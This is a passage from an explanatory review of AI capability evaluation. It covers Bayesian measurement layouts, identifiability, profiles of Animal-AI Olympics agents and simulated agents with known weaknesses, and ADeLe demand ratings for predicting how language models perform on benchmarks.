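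When a profile contains many numbers, most random changes make it much less probable, so they waste computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses equations from mechanics to choose better moves. The computer treats the current profile as a ball on a surface whose lowest points are the most probable profiles, pushes the ball in a random direction and calculates where it rolls. The calculation uses the slope of the surface, so PyMC needs formulas that change smoothly. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a version that Hoffman and Gelman published in 2014, stops each path when it starts to turn back on itself, so the user doesn't have to choose a path length.

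Burden and colleagues used this sampler with two chains for each agent. Each chain used its first 1,000 draws to tune its step size. They discarded these draws and kept the next 1,000 from each chain, which gave 2,000 complete profiles per agent. The average of the 2,000 navigation values is the navigation estimate, and their standard deviation is the spread. To predict a new instance, an evaluator can put each profile through the formulas and average the resulting probabilities. These steps take little computing power, and Burden and colleagues ran all their experiments on the free tier of an online service.

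A chain can get stuck in one region or move too slowly to cover the whole posterior, so researchers check it before they trust the results. Burden and colleagues report no divergences, which are places where the calculation of the ball's path breaks down. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report more extensive checks in *Beyond the high score*. They fitted a separate layout to each entry in the Melting Pot contest, which tests how well AI agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and ran four chains of 4,000 draws each. One check compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, which should be similar if the chains have found the same posterior. Another, the effective sample size, discounts draws that closely resemble the ones before them. It was above 7,000 for the bulk of every posterior and above 4,300 for the tails.

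A layout with the wrong formulas can pass all these checks, because they test only whether the sampler has found the posterior implied by the formulas and the prior. Sampling randomness is a minor concern. For a capability with a standard deviation of 1.08, 2,000 independent draws would give the mean to within about 0.02. Ten of the Olympics entrants that passed 26% of instances have navigation estimates between 0.34 and 0.37. If these ten passed the same instances, as their nearly identical profiles suggest, the differences come from the sampler alone. The uncertainty in each estimate is around 0.3, about ten times larger than these differences.

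### When different profiles fit the same results

A capability is *identifiable* if the available results could in principle determine its level. Suppose that every distant reward in a test is also small, and that an agent gets 42% of them. The layout multiplies navigation performance by visual performance, so the agent may score 0.6 on navigation at these distances and 0.7 on vision at these sizes. Scores of 0.7 on navigation and 0.6 on vision would fit equally well, and so would an agent that sees every reward but reaches only 42% of them. Testing the agent on more rewards of this kind would give a more precise estimate of its success rate, but would not favour any of the three explanations.

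Instances that vary the two demands separately can do so. The table shows the predicted success rates, assuming the agent can always reach a close reward and always see a large one.

| Explanation | Distant and small | Distant and large | Close and small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 0.6, vision 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Navigation 0.7, vision 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Navigation 0.42, vision 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

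One failure on a close, small reward would rule out perfect vision. Distinguishing predicted pass rates of 0.6 and 0.7 takes many more instances. With 100 distant, large rewards, the standard error of the pass rate is about 0.05, so the two predictions are only two standard errors apart. The estimate of an identifiable capability can still be very uncertain when there are few instances.

The posterior shows this ambiguity as a negative correlation between navigation and visual performance. If all the distant rewards are small, the two performances in each draw multiply to about 0.42, so draws with higher navigation performance have lower visual performance. A table that lists only a mean and standard deviation for each capability leaves out this correlation. It can also mislead because, if the evaluator gives the two performances the same prior, their estimates will be equal even when one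 is much weaker than the other.

Some of the 16 cooperation demands recorded for the 51 Melting Pot test scenarios cannot be separated in the data. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism are present in exactly the same scenarios. Teaching and sanctioning also always occur together. Tešić and colleagues sensibly kept only one demand from each group, but the "teaching" ability in their profiles could just as well be called a sanctioning ability. They also warn that some demands occur in only a handful of scenarios, which can leave the matching ability estimates too broad to distinguish one entry from another.

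Formulas can create the same ambiguity even when the demands vary independently. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applied measurement layouts to language models, with eight capabilities and about 19,500 benchmark questions. Its formula combines the margins for all the demands of a question and adds a constant, the *intercept*, before applying the logistic function. If every capability rises by 1 and the intercept falls by 1, the prediction for every question stays the same. Unless something fixes the intercept, the results can therefore show only which capabilities are stronger than others, not how high the whole profile is.

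In a test on 20 simulated agents, the correlation between the true and estimated average levels was 0.12 when each agent had its own intercept, so the estimates were almost useless for comparing overall levels. With one intercept shared by all the agents, the correlation rose to 0.98. The correlation for relative strengths and weaknesses was 0.92 either way. However, the model estimates a shared intercept from several systems together, so each profile depends partly on the others. The Olympics layout avoids this problem by having no intercept, which is equivalent to setting it to zero.

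Prunty and colleagues also had to fix the slope of the curve and give every capability the same weight. One agent's results can't show whether a capability counts for more or the agent has more of it.

A capability is also hard to estimate when nearly every task requires it, because the evaluator has few tasks without that demand for comparison. In the same simulations, under a rule that averages the margins, the correlation between true and estimated levels was between 0.61 and 0.73 for the three capabilities that at least 99% of questions require. It was 0.89 for object permanence, which only 36% of questions require. A rule that gives more influence to the weakest capability raised the first three correlations to between 0.83 and 0.92 but lowered the correlation for instrumental reasoning from 0.89 to 0.76. Prunty and colleagues adopted this second rule because it had the best worst-case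 recovery across capabilities. They acknowledge that they chose it for convenience and leave open whether real language models fail in the way it assumes.

Besides varying the demands separately, a test designer has to decide how difficult to make the instances. Under the plain logistic formula, the average information one result gives about a capability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This product is 0.25 when demand equals capability and about 0.045 when they are three units apart. One instance whose demand matches the agent's capability therefore gives as much information as five or six that are three units too easy or too hard. The designer doesn't know in advance where an agent's limit lies, so a first round has to cover the whole scale, and a second can concentrate on the levels where the agent starts to fail.

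Burden and colleagues recommend estimating each capability from a subset of tasks before moving on to tasks that combine several. If the standard deviations stay large, they suspect either that there are too few instances or that the layout lacks an important capability or bias.

### Profiles of 68 competition agents

The Animal-AI Olympics is a fair test of what an evaluator can learn from existing results, because it was not designed for this kind of analysis. Burden and colleagues knew nothing about the design of the 68 entrants they studied, and estimated each one's profile separately from its 69 pass-or-fail results. Success rates ranged from 4% to 99%. Neither capability had its own set of tasks, so both estimates for an agent come from the same 69 results.

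The priors were flat for navigation (0 to 5.3), vision (0 to 1.9) and noise (0 to 1), so every value within each range was equally probable before the test. The prior for bias was a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top row of the table shows the means and standard deviations of the navigation and vision priors, which follow from their limits.

| Agent | Success rate | Navigation | Vision |
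|---|---|---|---|
| Before any results | – | 2.65 ± 1.53 | 0.95 ± 0.55 |
| Trrrrr | 99% | 4.79 ± 0.41 | 1.85 ± 0.08 |
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
| ocorcoll-AI | 39% | 1.65 ± 0.90 | 0.31 ± 0.27 |
| cocel | 36% | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 |

Juohmaru's estimates hardly differ from the top row. Its 69 results narrowed the spread but left both means near the middle of their scales, where they would have been without any test. A middling estimate can mean that an agent has a middling capability or that the results contain little information about it, and only the standard deviation helps to distinguish the two.

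The results barely change the estimate of cocel's vision, which is 1.07 ± 0.51 compared with a prior of 0.95 ± 0.55. This is because the agent navigates poorly, so it rarely reaches a reward and has few chances to show whether it saw one. At a distance of 2, raising cocel's vision from the bottom of the scale to the top would increase its predicted success on a fairly large reward (size demand 0.5) by only about 5 percentage points. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the range that Burden and colleagues chose for vision. If they had used a range of 0 to 3.8, the prior mean would have been 1.9, and cocel's estimate would probably have been much higher on the same results.

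The range also makes estimates at the top of the scale look more precise than they are. Trrrrr's vision has a standard deviation of only 0.08, the smallest in the table, because the estimate is close to 1.9, the highest value the prior allows. On a longer scale the posterior would have spread upwards, since the results of an agent that passes everything don't show where it would begin to fail. Results near 0% have the same effect at the bottom of the scale.

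Agents with similar scores can have different inferred profiles. Ocorcoll-AI passed 39% of the instances and cocel 36%, a difference of about two instances. Ocorcoll-AI appears to have moderate navigation and poor vision, while cocel appears to have very poor navigation and perhaps moderate vision. A developer who believed these profiles would work on ocorcoll-AI's vision and cocel's navigation.

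The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the means suggest. The navigation estimates differ by 1.40 and their combined standard deviation is √(0.24² + 0.90²), or 0.93, so the agents are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. The vision estimates differ by 0.76 and their combined standard deviation is 0.58, so the agents are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. These differences are some evidence of opposite profiles, but they are not conclusive. The 68 agents also form 2,278 pairs, and someone who looks for a striking pair will find some that differ partly by chance.

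The two profiles' predictions also differ less than one might expect. For a large reward straight ahead at distance 2, leaving out noise and bias, the formulas predict that ocorcoll-AI succeeds 24% of the time and cocel 11%. For a small reward (size demand 1.5) right in front of the agent, where cocel's better vision ought to help, they predict 20% for ocorcoll-AI and 22% for cocel. Cocel's estimated navigation is so poor that it often misses even a reward at distance 0. Large rewards placed farther away would therefore be the most useful follow-up test for this pair.

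The bias estimates need even more caution. Burden and colleagues describe Thursday and Koozyt_Hiperdyne as having strong biases, with estimates of 1.14 (standard deviation 0.76) and −0.78 (standard deviation 0.98). Thursday's bias to the right is fairly probable. Koozyt_Hiperdyne's estimate, however, is less than one standard deviation from zero, and its spread is almost as wide as the prior's, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether that agent favours the left.

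Another agent, y.yang, passed 70% of instances, and its failures form a diagonal band across the grid of distance and size. No combination of navigation and vision in this layout produces such a band, so the model treats the failures as noise, at a level of 0.22. Burden and colleagues explain that when an agent succeeds so often, a little noise is enough to account for a few odd failures. An evaluator who looked only at y.yang's profile would see a fairly capable, slightly unreliable agent and miss the pattern in its failures.

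### Predicting results that the model had not seen

A standard deviation measures uncertainty on the assumption that the formulas are right. To test the formulas, an evaluator can set some results aside, estimate the profile from the rest and compare its predictions with what happened. Burden and colleagues scored the predictions with the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

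where p is the predicted probability of success and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. A prediction of 0.8 adds 0.04 if the agent passes and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who predicts 0.5 every time always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is the sum of two parts, calibration and refinement. For each group of instances with the same prediction p, let o be the share that the agent passed. *Calibration* is the average of (p − o)² over all instances, and it is low when predictions match pass rates, for example when the agent passes about 80% of the instances with a prediction of 80%. *Refinement* is the average of o × (1 − o) over all instances, and it is low when the groups separate likely passes from likely failures.

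For example, an agent that passes nine of ten close rewards and one of ten distant ones has an average of 50%. Predicting 0.5 for every task is perfectly calibrated, so the Brier score of 0.25 comes entirely from refinement. If a layout predicts 0.8 for close rewards and 0.2 for distant ones, its predictions are slightly too close to 0.5, which gives it a calibration term of 0.01. But its refinement term is only 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.10. If the next test contains only distant rewards and the agent again passes one in ten, both Brier scores stay the same, but 0.16 of the average's 0.25 now comes from poor calibration.

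For the Animal-AI Olympics, Burden and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the 69 instances (about 14), estimated each agent's capability profile from the rest, and used it to predict the agent's results on the instances set aside. They did this 15 times and averaged the Brier scores, where lower is better. For agents with success rates between 0.2 and 0.7, the measurement layout's predictions scored lower than predictions based only on the agent's average success rate.

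That range covers about half of the 68 entrants. Most of the rest passed more than 70%. For an agent that passes 99% of instances, predicting 0.99 every time gives a Brier score of about 0.01, which a layout with such a low limit on vision is unlikely to match. Even within the range, at least ten agents have almost the same profile, so the comparison involves fewer distinct cases than agents. The 15 repeats make the scores more stable but add no new evidence, because they reuse the same 69 instances, each serving as a test about three times.

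A plain average is also easy to beat because it ignores everything about the instance. For Melting Pot, Tešić and colleagues compared layouts with three methods that predict scores directly from the demands, without estimating capabilities. Both the layouts and these methods beat the average for most entries, so beating it shows that the recorded demands are informative but doesn't require estimating capabilities. A layout's numbers are also meant to describe the agent itself and carry over to different tasks. The Olympics test is not strong evidence that they would, since Burden and colleagues estimated capabilities and tested predictions on instances from the same competition.

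A wrong profile can also make good predictions. If distant rewards are always small, all three explanations of the 42% success rate predict the next distant reward equally well. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, discuss the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's demanding definition of validity. Under this definition, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Nobody has independent evidence that either condition holds for the Olympics entrants. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly how accurate the profiles are because they do not know these agents' true abilities, so they next used simulated agents whose abilities they had set themselves.

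## Blind tests on simulated agents with known capabilities

Burden and colleagues simulated 30 agents to check the inferred profiles. They thought it would be extremely difficult to train a varied set of real agents with chosen weaknesses, because so many abilities affect performance in a complex test. Each simulated agent is a rule that gives a probability of success for every task instance. A computer draws a pass or a failure with that probability, so no agent moves through an arena. If the rule makes an agent fail nearly every instance with a ramp, the correct diagnosis is a problem with ramps.

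Burden and colleagues split into two teams because someone who had written the rules would know what to look for in the results. Team A wrote the rules and generated the results. Team B built the object-permanence layout with its seven capabilities and estimated a profile for each agent without having seen the rules. Team B then recorded whether it thought each agent had object permanence and what it thought the agent's weakness was.

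### The test battery and the 30 agents

The instances came from O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites), a battery with over 13,000 instances that require object permanence and many more that do not. Burden and colleagues used 2,188 of them, of four kinds:

- Cup tasks adapt the cup test for primates. A reward drops behind one of three screens, and the agent has to climb a ramp to reach it and cannot come back.
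- In grid tasks, the reward drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- Chick tasks follow experiments by Chiandetti and Vallortigara with day-old chicks. A reward rolls away and the lights go out. In the dark it turns to one side and ends up behind a screen. When the lights come back on, the agent has to work out that the reward can only be there.
- Basic tasks test whether the agent can move to a reward, avoid lava and use ramps.

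The first three kinds also include control tasks with a visible reward. Only 36 chick instances require object permanence, compared with 359 cup instances and 191 grid instances.

Team A wrote four types of agent.

| Type | Number of agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Agent 2 passes every instance with probability 0.5 |
| One specific weakness ("Achilles heel") | 11 | Agent 9 passes with probability 0.95, or 0.1 if there is a ramp |
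| Context-specific | 12 | Agent 23 passes all basic and cup tasks and fails the rest |
| "Fraudster" | 2 | Agent 15 goes to where it last saw the reward |

The paper's counts for the four kinds of task add up to 2,780 rather than 2,188, and the agents' success rates suggest that the count for chick tasks is too high. Agent 19 passes only basic and chick tasks, and it succeeded on 53% of the instances, or about 1,160. Subtracting the 521 basic tasks leaves about 640 chick tasks, but the paper lists 1,231.

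### How close Team B came

Burden and colleagues report that Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It recognised all five reference agents and most of the agents with one specific weakness. The layout's estimate of Agent 9's ramp ability was 0.14, and the true value is about 0.11, because a ramp cuts the agent's probability of success from 0.95 to 0.1. Two agents that each strongly favoured one side had estimated biases of 6.3 and −6.3, far larger than any other agent's.

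Team B sometimes read too much into these numbers. Agent 5 passes every instance with probability 0.9 and has no side bias. Its estimated bias was −0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.24, which is weak evidence of a bias, but Team B recorded a slight bias to the right. Team B also got the direction wrong, because a negative number in this layout means left.

The 75% figure is also loose. Burden and colleagues graded each description on a colour scale from green to red, and their paper gives no rule for how accurate a description had to be to count as correct.

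Burden and colleagues also rescaled each capability to run from 0 to 1 and compared their estimates with the true values. They report the root-mean-square error for all 30 agents and for the 13 whose rules used only features in Team B's layout. This error is the square root of the average squared difference, so it gives large errors more weight. The last column shows the error for the other 17 agents, calculated from the other two columns. For object permanence, for example, it is √((30 × 0.28² − 13 × 0.13²) / 17), or about 0.35.

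| Capability | All 30 agents | The 13 agents with only modelled features | The other 17 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 | below 0.1 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

For object permanence and platforms, the error is more than twice as large when an agent's behaviour depends on something the layout leaves out. The large error for ramps probably has the same cause. Agents 19 and 20 succeed on most or all basic and chick tasks but fail nearly all cup and grid tasks, both of which contain ramps. The layout leaves out the type of task, so it estimated these agents' ramp abilities at 0.01 and 0.03.

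Vision is the only capability whose error is larger for the 13 agents that the layout should suit best, probably because this group includes reference agents whose results contain no information about vision. Agents 2 and 3 pass at a fixed rate whatever the size of the reward, so the estimate for each, 2.9 ± 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, is almost the same as the prior of 3.0 ± 1.7. Most of the other 17 agents see perfectly, and the layout correctly put them near the top of the scale. The larger error therefore does not mean that leaving out features improves estimates of vision.

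The context-specific agents have no obvious true level of object permanence. Agent 23 passes every cup task and fails every grid task, so any single number between "has it" and "lacks it" is a judgement call. The paper labels these agents "medium" or "low" but does not list the values used to calculate the error figures. Comparison with the truth is therefore much more reliable for an agent with one clear weakness, such as Agent 9.

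### Predicting the simulated agents' results

As with the Olympics entrants, Burden and colleagues tested each profile's predictions on a random 20% of the instances, here about 438. By the Brier scores in their table, the layout predicted results better than the agent's average success rate did for 21 agents, equally well for 4 and worse for 5. The improvement was large for Agent 9 (0.060 against 0.240) but small for Agent 18, which is confused by many hiding places (0.069 against 0.072).

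Three of the ties came from reference agents whose pass rate is fixed or nearly fixed, so no prediction can do much better than the average. The layout lost on five agents, all with success rates of 88% or more. On each of these, it separated likely passes from likely failures at least as well as the average did, but it lost because its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

Burden and colleagues suspect that there were too few instances to move the prior to such extreme success rates. This seems unlikely for Agent 1, which passes everything. Its profile is based on about 1,750 passes and no failures. With a flat prior on a single success rate, that record would give a predicted pass rate of 99.9%. Agent 1's Brier score of 0.022 instead matches a constant prediction of 85%.

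The limits on the capability scales are a more likely cause, as with the strongest Olympics entrants. Agent 1's estimated memory is 4.8 seconds with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which suggests that the estimate has reached the top of its range. When a reward stays out of sight for 4 seconds, the formula gives a memory performance of σ(0.8), or 0.69, so a perfect agent's predicted success on those instances cannot exceed 0.69, however many results the evaluator collects.

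### The agents that imitated object permanence

Agents 15 and 16 lack object permanence and go to where they last saw the reward. This rule works in cup and grid tasks because the reward disappears at its hiding place. It fails in some chick tasks because the reward changes direction in the dark, and an agent following the rule ends up in lava. Agent 15 always passes when the rule works and always fails otherwise. Agent 16 passes with probability 0.95 when the rule works and 0.25 otherwise.

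The layout estimated an object permanence of 50 for Agents 15 and 16, the same as for the perfect agent. Team B concluded that both had object permanence. It described Agent 15 as a high performer with no particular weakness and Agent 16 as slightly biased to the left.

The battery contains tasks that can expose this strategy. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain why cup and grid tasks belong alongside chick tasks. Going to where the reward was last visible solves the cup and grid tasks but not the chick tasks with a blackout. Going behind the largest wall solves many chick tasks, but it does not help in cup tasks, where the three walls are equal, or in grid tasks, which have no walls. Either strategy therefore cannot easily explain success on all three kinds of task.

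Agent 15's average gives a Brier score of 0.007, which corresponds to about 3 failures among the 438 instances set aside. A few failures can still be strong evidence if they occur on instances where competing explanations predict different results. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Agent 16 has real object permanence or follows the last-seen rule. On a chick task that defeats the rule, the chance of passing is 0.95 with object permanence and 0.25 with the rule. Each failure therefore favours the rule by 0.75 to 0.05, or 15 to 1, while each pass favours object permanence by 3.8 to 1. If the agent passes only a quarter of these tasks, the evaluator would soon have strong evidence that it follows the rule.

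Team B could not make this comparison because its layout did not include the last-seen rule as a possible explanation, or a feature recording whether a reward moved while out of sight. In the layout, chick tasks place only a small demand on object permanence because they have few hiding places. A lower estimate of object permanence would explain the failures on chick tasks, but it would also predict many failures on 12-hole grids, which these agents pass. The best fit is therefore a very high estimate, with the handful of failures on chick tasks treated as bad luck.

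Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. That would draw attention to the failures, but the formulas still couldn't explain them. Adding a capability for following rewards that move out of sight would be a more direct remedy.

Chick tasks alone would not be enough either. Voudouris and colleagues tested a program that heads for any reward it can see, turns away from lava and walks around walls, but remembers nothing. On the tasks that require object permanence, it passed 11% of the cup tasks and 4% of the grid tasks, but about 48% of the chick tasks. Agents that moved at random passed only 3% of those chick tasks. An evaluator who used only chick tasks might have concluded that a program with no memory had some object permanence.

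### A nearly perfect prediction with the wrong cause

Agent 23 passes all the basic and cup tasks and fails everything else. (The main text of Burden and colleagues' paper gives it a 10% pass rate on the other tasks, but their table of agents lists no such rate, which fits the agent's overall success rate of 51%.) Team B decided that the agent had trouble with platforms and low object permanence, but answered "maybe" when asked whether it had object permanence at all.

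The layout predicted this agent's results almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250 for the average. Of the tasks that require object permanence, only the cup tasks have no platforms, so "fails when there is a platform" and "fails grid and chick tasks" give the same predictions for those instances. The layout had a variable for platforms but none for the type of task, so it attributed the failures to platforms. Burden and colleagues call this assessment reasonable, which it was given the evidence Team B had.

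To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would need instances that the test did not contain, such as those in the last two rows of the table.

| Instance | Result under Agent 23's real rule | Expected result if platforms were the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cup task, no platform | pass | pass |
| Grid task with a platform | fail | fail |
| Chick task with a platform | fail | fail |
| Visible reward on a platform, basic task | pass | fail |
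| Four-hole grid without a platform | fail | pass |

An evaluator could collect thousands of results on the first three rows without learning which explanation is right. The predictions that looked nearly perfect would be wrong almost every time on the last two. A developer who trusted the profile would train the agent on platforms, and the agent would keep failing the grid tasks.

The object permanence estimate of 33 ± 11 was also easy to misread as middling next to the perfect agent's 50. A uniform distribution from about 14 to 52 has the same mean and standard deviation, as expected if passes on the cup tasks rule out low levels and nothing else narrows the range. The layout attributed the failures on the harder tasks to platforms, so those failures revealed little about object permanence. The estimate therefore means that the agent had at least enough object permanence for three cups,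 and Team B had little basis for calling it low.

Accurate prediction, as measured by a low Brier score, thus shows only that a profile captures some pattern in the results, and is weak evidence that the profile identifies the right cause. A profile can also be correct when prediction is poor. Team B correctly identified Agent 1 as perfect even though the layout predicted its results less accurately than a plain average did.

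### A memory problem that looked like poor object permanence

Agent 17 has object permanence but a poor memory, so it struggles when the reward stays out of sight for longer. The layout detected the memory problem, estimating 2.7 seconds for this agent and 4.8 for the perfect agent. It also estimated the agent's object permanence at only 28 out of about 50, and Team B listed slight weaknesses in both memory and object permanence.

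Burden and colleagues attribute the mistake to the layout's structure, which makes object permanence depend on memory. The units may have made it worse. The main text's formula for object-permanence demand multiplies time by the number of hiding places, so with eight hiding places, one more second out of sight adds 8 to that demand but only 1 to the memory demand. Because neither formula has a slope, object permanence can account for a sudden drop in success as the delay grows, while memory can account only for a gradual one. If Agent 17's success drops suddenly at some delay, the best fit would assign part of that drop to object permanence.

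The error doesn't show in the standard deviation, which is only 0.4 for Agent 17's object permanence. This puts the perfect agent's level of 50 at 55 standard deviations from the estimate. The error doesn't show in the predictions either, which had a Brier score of 0.090 against 0.166 for the average (lower is better).

An evaluator could separate the two weaknesses by keeping the delay fixed and varying the number of hiding places. If the agent only forgets after a certain time, its success rate should stay the same, but if it has an object permanence of 28, it should fail more often as the number of hiding places increases.

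Agent 18 shows that part of the problem is what the label means. Team A gave it object permanence but made it perform worse when there were more hiding places, and Team B reported slightly low object permanence. In this layout, object permanence includes keeping track of many hiding places, so Team B's answer was correct by its own definition and wrong by Team A's.

### How far the results carry over to real agents

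The simulated agents are much simpler than trained ones. Most of their rules depend on one or two features, which makes a single weakness easy to find. A computer also drew each result separately, so the results are independent given the agent's capabilities, as the layout assumes.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error, can behave in ways that few people would write into a rule. Voudouris and colleagues trained ten such agents, five with each of two algorithms, on different selections of tasks. One passed 70% of the grid tasks with a visible reward but only 18% of the basic tasks, which are supposed to be easier. Another, trained only on basic tasks, passed 75% of them, while an agent that used the same algorithm but also trained on harder tasks passed 5%. A layout that treats basic navigation as a requirement for everything else would fit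 these patterns poorly.

Both teams in Burden and colleagues' test also knew O-PIAAGETS and the general abilities and biases it involves. Team B did not know which agents had trouble with lava or favoured one side, but it knew that lava and sides were worth modelling. Someone evaluating an unfamiliar system would have less prior knowledge. Even with this advantage, Team B left out screen colour, which determined many of Agent 7's and Agent 8's failures. It attributed Agent 7's failures to lava alone, which was only part of the cause, and wrongly inferred that Agent 8 had a slight problem with lava.

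The prediction test has a different limitation. The instances used to estimate profiles and those used to test predictions came from the same pool, so any coincidence in the battery, such as platforms appearing in every grid task, was present in both. Burden and colleagues argue, but did not test, that the layout would predict results better than an average if the mix of tasks changed, for example if an evaluator removed the easy instances. This is plausible for Agent 9, whose profile identifies the real weakness, but Agent 23's predictions would fail once platforms appeared in basic tasks. A harder test would estimate each profile without any chick tasks and then predict the results on those tasks. Agents 15 and 16 could then fail where the layout predicts success.

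## Capability profiles of language models from annotated benchmarks

In an arena, an evaluator can measure how far away a reward is or how long it stays hidden. A benchmark question for a language model is only text, and no measurement of it shows how much reasoning or knowledge the answer requires. Someone has to judge how much of each capability each question demands. Experts can do this for a small test, but language-model benchmarks contain many thousands of questions.

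In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) made the work practical by writing detailed rubrics and having a language model apply them. Their collection, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They used it to profile 15 language models. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, which newer systems have since overtaken. The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

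### Rating the demands of a question

ADeLe has 18 demand scales. Eleven describe cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five describe knowledge, for example of the natural sciences or of everyday life. The other two, atypicality and volume, describe what makes a question harder without requiring another skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, which matters because a model may remember an answer from its training data. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. If a test combines ten easy additions into one question and requires all ten answers to be correct, a model has more chances to make a mistake, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

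Every question also has a nineteenth number, its unguessability, which is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong. For a multiple-choice question with four options, this is 75%.

Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three example questions for each level. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, not where Anne has since moved it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

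In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues define a question as level L if a random group of 10^L people has a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. If a share p of people can answer, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(10^L), so p is about 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3. The Sally-Anne example does not fit this definition, because only about 3 people in 10,000 would pass a level 4 question, yet most young schoolchildren pass this one. It seems safer to read the levels as an ordered scale defined by the examples in the rubrics.

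GPT-4o rated every question on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated 50 questions for each scale and then settled on a shared rating by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgements over several rounds. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when ratings vary as much as random ones would. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus. Some of this agreement is easy to reach, because many questions make no demand on a given scale. On the spatial scale, GPT-4o and the human consensus both gave level 0 to 29 of the 50 questions.

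### Reading a capability level from a success curve

Zhou and colleagues estimate each capability separately. For example, to measure natural science, they sort the questions by their level on that scale and plot the share the model answers correctly at each level. A question at level 2 for science might also need level 5 logic, so they keep only questions for which no other demand is rated higher than the one they are studying. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions on the science scale, and the model answered 62% of them correctly.

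They then fit a falling logistic curve to the plotted points. The capability level is the demand at which the curve crosses 50%, which for this model is 4.3. In practice they calculate the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. The result is almost the same when the curve starts near 100%, and unlike the crossing point it can never be negative.

Zhou and colleagues point out that copying the 699 level-5 science questions 500 times would cut Llama's average from 62% to below 40% but leave its capability level at 4.3.

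However, excluding questions where another demand is higher still leaves those where another demand is equally high. A model might have all the science knowledge it needs but succeed at level-4 logic only half the time. If every level-4 science question also needs level-4 logic, the model's science curve will cross 50% at level 4, and its profile will show a limit on its knowledge that does not exist. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how demands correlate in the battery. A measurement layout includes both demands in one formula, so it can use questions with difficult science and easy logic to determine which demand caused the failures.

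The ratings stop at 5+, so Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume zero success, and give it half the total weight in the fit. Levels above 5 need particular caution because the profile of a model that still does well at level 5 depends partly on this assumption.

The profiles show differences that an average hides. Knowledge levels depend mostly on a model's size. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering have higher levels for logic and mathematics, picking out relevant information, and modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions involve the last of these.

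The ratings also help explain why researchers have disagreed about whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone who saw only one of these scores could claim that the model reasons well or that it hardly reasons at all. According to the ratings, the easy half mostly requires level 3 logic and mathematics and the hard half mostly requires level 4, and the model's limit is around these levels. In another benchmark, RIMO, models did worse when they had to write proofs instead of giving a number. Its creators interpreted this as a weakness in mathematical reasoning, but the proof questions also have clearly higher ratings for verbal expression, so the scores alone cannot show which of the two caused the drop.

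### Predicting success on new tasks and benchmarks

ADeLe's best-known results are its predictions, which come from random forests rather than from the capability profiles. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on that model's results. The forest takes the 19 numbers for a question outside the training set and outputs a probability that the model will answer correctly.

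Zhou and colleagues scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. "New" means that they withheld the whole task or the whole benchmark from training.

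| Input to the random forest | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most informative numbers | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

(Two captions in the supplement swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks. The preprint, which gives 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks, shows which is which.)

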